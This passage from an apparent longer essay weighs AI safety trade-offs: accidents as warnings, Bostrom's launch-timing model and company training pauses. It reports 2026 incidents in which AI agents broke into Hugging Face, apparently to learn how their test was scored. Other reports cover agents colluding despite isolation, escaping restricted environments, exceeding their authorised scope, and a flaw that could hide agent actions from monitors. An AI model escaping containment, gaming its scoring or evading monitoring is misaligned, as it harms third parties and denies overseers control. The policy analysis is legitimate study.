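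Another reply is that we could reduce the damage when failure comes. Cappelen and colleagues answer that undoing harm is often harder than preventing it, just as cancelling the ripples from a rock thrown into a pond takes far more precision than throwing the rock. Mitigation can also make the timing of a failure less predictable, which increases the expected damage if damage rises steeply with power. In the example, a certain failure at power 10 causes 100 units of damage, but an even chance of failure at power 5 or power 15 causes 125 on average.

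They concede, however, that some measures both prevent failures and reduce the damage from those that still happen. Handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber get higher, and she could also grab one if she fell. If a measure delayed failure from power 4 to power 5 but halved the damage at power 5, the damage would fall from 16 to 12.5. This matters because many AI safety measures may be more like handles than chalk. Keeping an AI agent away from the open internet, for example, makes some failures less likely and limits what the agent can do when others occur.

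The remaining replies concern what happens after the first failure. One is that AI's benefits might outweigh even a final catastrophe, but the philosophers think this is far too speculative to gamble on. Another is that a bigger failure might teach people more. The philosophers answer that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb. That would be true if each climb began from the ground, but AI developers keep their chips, methods and trained models after an accident, so they resume from where they were. If they failed at every level of power from 4 to 10, the total damage would be 371.

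In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues discuss the possibility that an early failure would be too mild to stop anyone from developing AI, while a later, larger one would end development permanently. They call this idea somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it. If it is right, milder failures are less useful as warnings.

### Visible faults and hidden ones

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2025) makes a related argument that does not require failure to be certain. Company leaders and politicians can understand some safety problems and are unlikely to allow a system's release until those are solved. They may allow its release with other problems unsolved because they do not notice or understand them. Solving a visible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones. Wei Dai concludes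 that, for someone trying to prevent extinction, work on highly visible problems may do little good or even cause harm.

*Problems I've tried to legibilize* includes people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good as an example of a hidden problem. It is much harder for a company to test for this tendency than to test whether its chatbot insults users.

The main doubt about this argument is whether leaders really hold back over problems they can see. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". But OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Leaders evidently hold back sometimes,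 so fixing visible faults probably brings some releases forward.

Even so, researchers have to solve some visible problems first. They may need to learn to control today's models before they can work out how to control stronger ones. A visible fault can also hurt people now, as OpenAI's sycophantic update may have done, and leaving it in place would let that harm continue for the sake of a delay that might never come.

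Wei Dai wants researchers to make hidden problems visible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. He does not recommend leaving visible faults alone so that they cause accidents. If a researcher can show a minister in a laboratory how a system deceives its operators, the minister gets the warning without anyone having to be hurt.

### Why some accidents change policy

A warning can work even if it tells people nothing new. Grace (2021) discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison of the public to people in a room filling with smoke. Each sees the others sitting calmly and stays put to avoid seeming panicky. A fire alarm lets them all leave without embarrassment. An AI accident might likewise let politicians voice worries they already have but do not want to be the first to express.

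Governments face a similar difficulty with each other, since none wants to stop while its rivals continue. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that an accident could give governments an obvious place to start, such as a ban on the capability that caused it. They think a large accident is more likely to produce a ban than a small one, but also less likely to happen. They add two conditions: AI must clearly have caused the accident, and there must be no easy fix that would prevent it from happening again.

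The number of deaths alone does not predict how people respond to an accident. Nobody was injured in the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, yet it did lasting damage to nuclear power in the United States. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of passenger airships. Cars kill more than a million people a year worldwide, but they keep getting bigger. People know what a car crash is and think they know how to avoid one, whereas a meltdown is unfamiliar and makes the technology itself seem unsafe. Nuclear power and airships also had commercial problems, and people remember these two accidents because the technologies declined afterwards.

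It may be hard to establish that AI was responsible for a disaster. Suppose an AI system that manages an electricity grid causes blackouts during a cold week and several hundred people die. The grid company might blame the storm, its software supplier might blame old equipment, and local politicians might blame each other. By the time investigators traced the fault, most people would have settled on an explanation and stopped paying attention. Tracing a pandemic to AI would be even harder. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began, and a virus designed with a chatbot's help might carry no sign of that help.

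For a warning to work, people must also conclude that they want less AI development. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could then argue that the world urgently needs better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked a chatbot into helping, the companies could say that a cleverer chatbot would have detected the trick. Military successes are even less likely to make people want restraint, because a general whose opponent has used AI to win a battle will probably want more AI.

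Finally, a workable response has to be ready when the warning comes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. COVID-19 seemed an ideal moment to restrict experiments that make viruses more dangerous. But according to If Anyone Builds It, these experiments continued largely unrestricted around the world as of August 2025, and the issue had become so politicised that agreement might be harder than before.

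Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to prepare for this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. They propose an "off switch", the laws, institutions and chip monitoring that governments would need to stop dangerous AI work. They argue that even people who doubt a halt is necessary should want governments to be able to impose one. Such preparation raises p, the chance that people respond to an accident as hoped, without making anyone less safe in the meantime.

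### Accidents that reassure people

The forum post about a robot uprising uses "inoculation" to mean that a mild disaster could protect humanity from a fatal one. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses the same comparison to argue the opposite, that a small accident may inoculate people against their fear of AI. Once they see that they have survived, they worry less about the next accident.

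There is already some evidence that people may ignore early AI failures. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, some people argued around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI system lied to its makers or tried to escape. Researchers have since observed both in laboratory tests, and most people have taken little interest. The incidents were mild and the tests contrived, so this indifference was partly reasonable. But if each new attempt is only slightly more capable than the last, people may never come to see one as news.

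How often a warning succeeds also depends on what counts as success. In the forum discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, one participant considered a proposed definition that requires an accident to change the minds of half of sceptics, and thought that even COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about pandemics that could end humanity. Under a less demanding definition, the participant expected plenty of warnings, such as AI employees that embezzle money and assistants that threaten their users.

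An accident may also not happen in time to serve as a warning. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on workers who lose their jobs to AI and might press governments for a ban. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would last. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, under a law that arose partly from worries about automation. Angry workers in one country also have little influence on governments elsewhere, and the more an economy relies on AI, the harder AI becomes to remove.

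### Causing an accident on purpose

Anyone who accepts losing 10,000 lives to save 8 million has to explain why nobody should cause the accident deliberately. A consequentialist cannot simply answer that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention the less violent possibility that people who want a ban might fake an accident.

An AI accident caused deliberately as a warning is evidence that a person misused AI, not that AI is hard to control, so anyone it frightened would learn the wrong lesson. If investigators discovered who was behind it, everyone who had warned about AI would lose credibility, and governments might dismiss the next real accident as another fraud. The people who caused it also could not be sure of keeping it small, because that would require predicting precisely what a dangerous system would do, and a system that predictable would be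 much less worrying.

A deliberate accident would also use its victims as a means, which many people would reject even if it saved more people than it harmed. It is seldom necessary. Near-accidents may be enough to persuade people, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest, and researchers can stage demonstrations with volunteers and isolated computers. A demonstration is less frightening than a disaster, but its audience can ask questions, and other researchers can repeat it.

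### The agent incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The group was a little like the swarm in the forum post. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

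METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been in contact with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests since April, and that harmful software from one model had run on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Later that month OpenAI revealed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

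One condition for a warning is that AI's role is clear, and these incidents met it unusually well. Nobody seriously disputed that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, because the agents' developer admitted it and an outside organisation confirmed it. Investigators also reconstructed the events within weeks, which would be far harder after a pandemic.

They did less well on the others. The known damage was to computer systems, so the public had no deaths to mourn. People could also blame the tests instead of the agents, since Anthropic had set up its tests incorrectly and OpenAI had failed to contain its agents. Both explanations suggest fixes that would not change the models' abilities. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a more powerful model, on 3 September, less than two months after the attack.

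### What governments and companies did next

By early October, governments and companies had taken many steps that look like responses to the incidents. But some had begun before them, and only two of the eight steps listed here are binding law.

| Step | Connection with the incidents | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in training | Direct | Voluntary |
| Senate inquiry into OpenAI | Direct | Imposes no safety rules |
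| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Probable, but not the only cause | Voluntary |
| White House accord with six companies | Unclear | Voluntary |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Unclear | Diplomatic agreement |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Began earlier | Could lead to enforcement |
| New York's law on frontier developers | Passed earlier | Binding from January 2027 |
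| EU delay to rules on high-risk AI | Decided earlier | Binding, but relaxes existing duties |

The clearest effects were on OpenAI. It paused some training and, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, began revising its safety rules. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the company over the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). An inquiry can force a company to explain itself, but Congress would still have to pass a law to change what the company may do.

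On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The incidents probably made these promises easier to make. But Amodei also wrote in the essay that AI systems were beginning to improve themselves, which would have worried him even if no agent had attacked anyone.

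OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation three days earlier, but the White House chose a voluntary agreement. In mid-September, President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump's change of tone within two weeks suggests that pressure had been building, but the incidents were only one source of it, along with the models' growing power and the companies' own appeals.

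The agreement with China is also hard to explain by the incidents alone. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the agreement included a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The breach at Hugging Face may have shown both governments why they needed such a channel, but they also had much older reasons to worry about each other's AI.

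The dates rule out some explanations. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies became public on 30 September, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) shows that New York had finished amending its law by April. The European Union's changes took effect on 27 July, a week after OpenAI identified its agents, so legislators must have agreed on them earlier. Those changes postponed the duties on high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, and they took effect despite the attack.

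None of the binding rules in the table came from the incidents, although three months is a short time to pass a law, and an accident with many victims might have moved legislators faster. The early response was strongest in steps that companies could take alone, which are also the easiest to reverse. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that in February Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In terms of the inequality, the incidents changed behaviour quickly, so p was fairly high for the companies involved, but q is doubtful as long as each company can change its mind when a rival moves ahead.

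The incidents also weaken the case for allowing failures. OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to run safe tests when their agents broke into other organisations, which shows that accidents happen even when companies try to prevent them. Relaxing safety to get another accident would therefore expose people to harm for a warning that is likely to come anyway. Legislators would gain more from the next accident if they had a bill ready.

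## Slowing the most capable AI at the cost of delayed benefits

Companies and governments can slow the development of frontier models now, without waiting for an accident, to give researchers more time to make the next ones safe. The delay harms people who would have benefited from those models, including patients who die before AI helps find a treatment that would have saved them.

### What people lose by waiting

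Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If a very advanced AI could prevent all of these deaths, delaying it by even a week would mean more than a million more deaths.

Nobody knows how many deaths AI could prevent, or how soon. Suppose a new model would lead researchers to a drug that saves 100,000 lives a year. If delaying the model by six weeks also delayed the drug by six weeks, about 11,500 more people would die. But the drug would still have to pass clinical trials, and a company would have to manufacture it. If those stages could make up nine-tenths of the lost time, the number would fall to about 1,150. If researchers could have found the same drug with existing models, the delay would cause none of these deaths. A pause in training new models leaves existing ones in use, so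 it delays only the benefits that require new ones.

Some people who want to slow AI down take the harm of delaying its benefits seriously. Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he started out as a biologist, hoping to find better treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family. He went into AI because he thought it would be the best way to speed up that work. He wants a slower pace because he thinks the size of the danger depends on how carefully companies build AI.

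### Launching now or never

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned that AI far more capable than people could destroy humanity. His new paper asks when it would be best to launch such a system, considering only the interests of people alive today. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die a little later.

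His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

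(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

On these assumptions, people alive today should prefer a launch to no launch ever, as long as the chance that it kills them all is below about 97 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. It would rise to 67 per cent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

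### How long to wait

Launching now and never launching are seldom the only options, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Each year of waiting makes the launch less dangerous, but some people die during that year who might have lived for centuries.

Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, which he sets at 1/40 or 2.5 per cent, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07 per cent. Let r be the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent of its current level each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time implies that people should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

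(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

With these numbers, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to 0.0243 / 0.1304, or 18.6 per cent. At that level, another year of research would cut the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during the year, and about four-fifths of them, or 2 per cent of all people, would have survived an immediate launch.

The starting risk affects how long it takes to reach this threshold, but not the threshold itself. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, it takes 9.4 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the waiting times below for safety progress of 10 per cent a year, and the other columns follow from the same assumptions.

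| Risk if launched today | Best wait | People who die waiting | Chance of surviving to benefit, after the best wait | Chance if launched today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 20% | 8 months | 2% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 21% | 64% | 50% |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 29% | 58% | 20% |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 32% | 55% | 5% |

Waiting makes almost no difference if the starting risk is 20 per cent, but a very large one if it is 80 per cent. If a decision-maker launched at once believing the risk was 20 per cent, and it was really 80 per cent, most people would lose their chance of survival.

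The speed of safety research matters just as much. In Bostrom's model, if the starting risk is 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because waiting achieves too little. The best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, 3.9 years at 50 per cent and 1.7 years at 90 per cent. Waits are longest when the starting risk is extreme and progress is slow. At a starting risk of 99 per cent, the best wait is 58 years if the risk falls by 0.1 per cent a year, and with no progress the best choice is never to launch.

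In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban. They think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Bostrom's model doesn't refute them, since putting that belief into his formula would also give a very long delay.

### How much the assumptions matter

In Bostrom's model, the best delay grows if people give benefits 3 per cent less weight for each year of waiting, because the distant centuries then count for less. It rises from eight months to 2.6 years at a starting risk of 20 per cent, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years at 50 per cent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to zero at the 20 per cent risk and 6.7 years at the 50 per cent risk.

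Two other changes to the basic model make more difference. One is to assume that superintelligence adds 20 years to the average life instead of 1,360. If safety progress cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, people should then wait until it falls to 6.4 per cent. That takes nearly 11 years if the risk starts at 20 per cent and more than 19 years if it starts at 50 per cent. In Bostrom's version, the wait from 20 per cent is eight months.

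The death rate Bostrom assumes during the wait is also open to question. Later versions of his model let the rate fall sharply or double once the system is ready, but they start from 2.5 per cent a year. In a population of 8 billion, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million implied by his own daily figure. He chose the rate to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, but most of those deaths are decades away, when today's young people grow old. At the present rate, a wait of 9.4 years would see about 7 per cent of the population die, not 21 per cent. Using the present rate in the formula, with a starting risk of 50 per cent, makes the best wait nearly 20 years. People alive today will die faster as they age, so on Bostrom's other assumptions the best wait is probably between 9.4 and 20 years.

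His conclusion that delays should usually last only a few years is therefore less secure than it looks. It holds if safety research is fast or if superintelligence would nearly end ageing. If neither is true, a person who cares only about people now living could reasonably want to wait a decade or two.

### Pausing late

Bostrom also asks when a pause would do the most good. Until a superintelligent system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it in isolation and use it to help with the research. He therefore expects a burst of progress just after developers build the system and before they release it widely.

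In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first three and a half months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, and 5 per cent a year for five years after that. A starting risk of 20 per cent would fall to about 14 per cent after the first period and 10.5 per cent after the second. Under the model, the best time to launch is at the end of the second period, 1.3 years after the system is ready. The best time is the same for a starting risk of 50 per cent, although the remaining chance of killing everyone would then be about 26 per cent.

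When superintelligence is still years away, the best plan in the model is often to get there faster and then pause, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, researchers run safety tests along the way, and the best plan is to launch quickly if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. He adds that this works only if the people in charge let the results affect their decision.

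The advice to hurry through the early stages and stop later is risky if nobody can tell when to stop. A company that followed it might find that its system was already dangerous during testing, as OpenAI did in July 2026. It would also need to stop when its system was most valuable and its rivals were closest behind.

### Future people, the young and the old

Bostrom's largest omission is people who have not been born. He says he has set that question aside for later work. If everyone dies, those people will never exist, and some philosophers regard that as by far the greatest part of the loss. Bostrom himself argued in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* that even a very long delay could be right if it made extinction less likely.

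As a rough calculation, suppose that delaying superintelligence by a year leads to 62 million deaths. The delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives in a world of 8 billion people. If 100 billion future people count equally, a cut of 0.06 points is enough. With a trillion future people, the required cut would be too small for anyone to measure.

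People alive today also have different interests. Someone who is 80 or gravely ill may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer launch. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to badly off people, such as the sick and the poor, favours launching sooner. One could object that a person who has reached 70 has had a full life, so the young deserve priority. He replies that old people often don't see it that way. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

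The comparison with surgery also obscures the question of consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a handful of companies would decide whether to launch superintelligence, and everyone else would share the risk. Even if the gamble raised average life expectancy, a young person with a good life could fairly object that nobody had asked them. A delay would also be imposed without consent, including on dying patients, but it would leave most other people alive to change their minds.

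### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley object in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that giving overwhelming weight to the existence of future generations would require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on people now for minuscule reductions in the risk of extinction. Most voters don't care about future generations nearly that much, so a democratic government could not follow such a policy.

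Shulman and Thornley think governments don't need the argument, because the danger to people alive today is large enough. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10 per cent, the risk of one from engineered pandemics at 3 per cent, and the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent. Together these come to about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people out of a population of up to 9 billion. The average American therefore has roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

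Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on saving lives, based on what people would pay to reduce their own risk of death. Suppose each American would pay $1,000 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of death. A measure that cut everyone's risk of dying from AI by one in 1,000 would then be worth $10,000 per person, or about $3.4 trillion for a population of 340 million. That would justify a considerable slowdown even without counting future generations.

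Shulman and Thornley admit that the estimates of risk are shaky, and those for AI are the most speculative. But they argue that their case often requires only that the risks exceed some low value. They also think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of extinction almost as much as one based on concern for future generations. People who care about the far future could still try to persuade others to pay for extra protection, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild.

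Their method would require officials considering a pause in AI development to count the delayed medical benefits as well as the reduced danger. An official who believed in Bostrom's 1,400-year lives would have to include them, and might then oppose a pause that seemed to everyone else to sacrifice little. The method can't settle that disagreement, but it requires each side to state how much it expects AI to achieve and how much safer a delay would make AI. It also gives a government reasons it could defend to voters who will lose out from the delay.

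### OpenAI's pauses

AI companies tried delays of weeks, much shorter than the delays of years that philosophers debated. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

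OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens behaviour that scores well, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributed the pause to the attack and to early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Smaller training runs continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted, but the largest planned run was still on hold.

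OpenAI said that the tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a sum. It did report that its new system for monitoring the models used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the computing it monitored. That expense continues after training resumes, so the total loss may be greater than two weeks of training.

The pause did not solve the problem. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. That month it also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

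OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, ending the 11-day pause it had begun in September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and barred internet access during training.

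That is good evidence that even a short pause can make a company's systems safer if its staff have specific work to do during it, but it doesn't show that 11 days were enough. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

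### Anthropic's delay

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it also held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. A company can evidently delay a product without a pledge, but outsiders then have no way to predict when it will.

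In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No accident had prompted the delay. StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces the passage from the essay.

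Smaller-scale research continued, which will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

| What stopped | Reason | Length | Known cost |
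|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models for release, summer | Attack on Hugging Face; Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks | Delayed research; monitoring that uses about 20% extra computing |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models, September | A model reached the internet | 11 days | Lost training time |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, November | Higher safety standard | At least six weeks | Part of its lead; staff moved from other work |

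Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining begins. It also notes that the company kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares started trading. The shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning Amodei announced the delay, although index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

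The doubts are fair, but Tech Trenches accepts that the delay probably happened. Anthropic had listed it in October among the business risks in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It also warned there that safety measures could slow it compared with its competitors. The blog's stronger point is that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safe enough, so it can end the delay whenever it likes.

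If the delay sets superintelligence back by six weeks, and superintelligence would have saved everyone who dies in that time, the delay will lead to 7 million deaths. To save as many people, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points. Both assumptions strongly favor the case against delay. Other companies may reach superintelligence first, in which case Anthropic's six-week delay will hardly affect when it arrives.

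### Why pausing alone costs a company so much

One company's delay is nearly harmless to patients because other companies keep developing AI, but this also makes the delay less useful. If five companies are equally likely to build a dangerous system first, a pause by one of them reduces the danger by at most a fifth. The company that pauses bears the full loss of customers, staff and investment, while most of any gain in safety goes to other people.

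Suppose there are two companies, and each company's pause makes both safer by an amount worth 2 units to each. A company that pauses loses 1 unit from the delay. If only one company pauses, it also loses customers worth 3 units to its rival, which gains the same amount.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | Each gains 3 | Company loses 2, rival gains 5 |
| Company continues | Company gains 5, rival loses 2 | Neither gains |

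Whatever the rival does, the company gains 2 units more by continuing than by pausing. The rival is in the same position, so both continue and gain nothing, although each would have gained 3 units if both had paused. A penalty of more than 2 units for continuing would make pausing the better choice for both.

A company with a comfortable lead has less to lose, because its customers have no better alternative. If it lost only half a unit from customers leaving while it paused alone, it would come out ahead. Bostrom considers this the most attractive kind of pause, since it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up. But Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead.

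OpenAI's pauses fit the example less well than Anthropic's. A company that stops its own agents from breaking into other people's computers avoids lawsuits and lost customers even if no rival does. Companies may therefore pause alone to repair a known fault. They have much less reason to pause for general alignment research, which might take years and would help everyone.

### Employees and executives ask for rules

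In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They also wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a pause.

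*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September, after Amodei's first essay on the subject, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also putting off its share sale for the rest of the year while it worked on safety. Anthropic went ahead with its sale in November and raised $81.3 billion.

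In his second essay, Amodei asked Congress for rules that would bind every frontier company. These would include risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. The rules would also let the government block a model's training or release. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, with an exemption for safety research.

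Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would require companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. But Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, observed that such calls had produced no new laws or real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

A common rule would change the payoffs in the example because no American company could gain customers by ignoring it. Smaller safety gains could then justify a pause, since each company would lose less by stopping. Outside evaluators would answer part of Tech Trenches' objection, because someone other than Anthropic could confirm that training had stopped.

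### The case against slowing down

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to shield themselves from competition. He argues that large companies can easily pay for audits, but the many firms that build small custom models cannot. His objection would be strongest if the rules covered those firms. Congress could exempt models below a certain level of ability, though safety campaigners warn that small models can also be dangerous, especially if anyone can download and alter them.

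According to Huamani and Chan, Trump has pushed back against a slowdown, and his government doesn't want the United States to lose its advantage over China. Amodei says this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which limits how long American companies could safely wait. A six-week pause across the whole American industry would use up between a ninth and a quarter of such a lead, but a two-year pause would let China take the lead unless it paused too.

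Amodei accepts this argument. He calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can make it safe. Lifland (2026), of the research group AI Futures Project, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refuses, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without falling behind.

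If the negotiations in Lifland's plan failed, America would have given up part of its lead and gained only the research done in the meantime. Amodei's plan gives up less, but it achieves little if alignment needs many years. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi makes a related criticism of Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier while setting an example of responsible behaviour. thezvi thinks that competing encourages others to go faster and that the example Anthropic sets is far from adequate.

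An agreement with China would need some way to detect cheating. Bostrom suggests that the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres were idle. A short agreement like this would be easier to check than a ban on all dangerous research, and either side could leave it without much loss if the other cheated.

Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. If it came too early and nothing went wrong, people might refuse a later pause even if they needed it. Research could move to less careful companies or to the military. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced in a sudden jump when it ended. And a temporary pause could become permanent, because each time the launch date arrived, people might prefer to wait a little longer. This would be time inconsistency in reverse,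 with a government failing to end a delay it had meant to be short.

Some of these dangers apply much more to a worldwide ban than to a delay of a few weeks with a fixed end. Anthropic's six-week delay will not create a global police state or leave a vast stock of unused chips. But a pause short enough to avoid such problems may also be too short to achieve much, unless researchers have a particular fault to fix or system to test at the time.

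## When the trade-off is defensible: the cases compared

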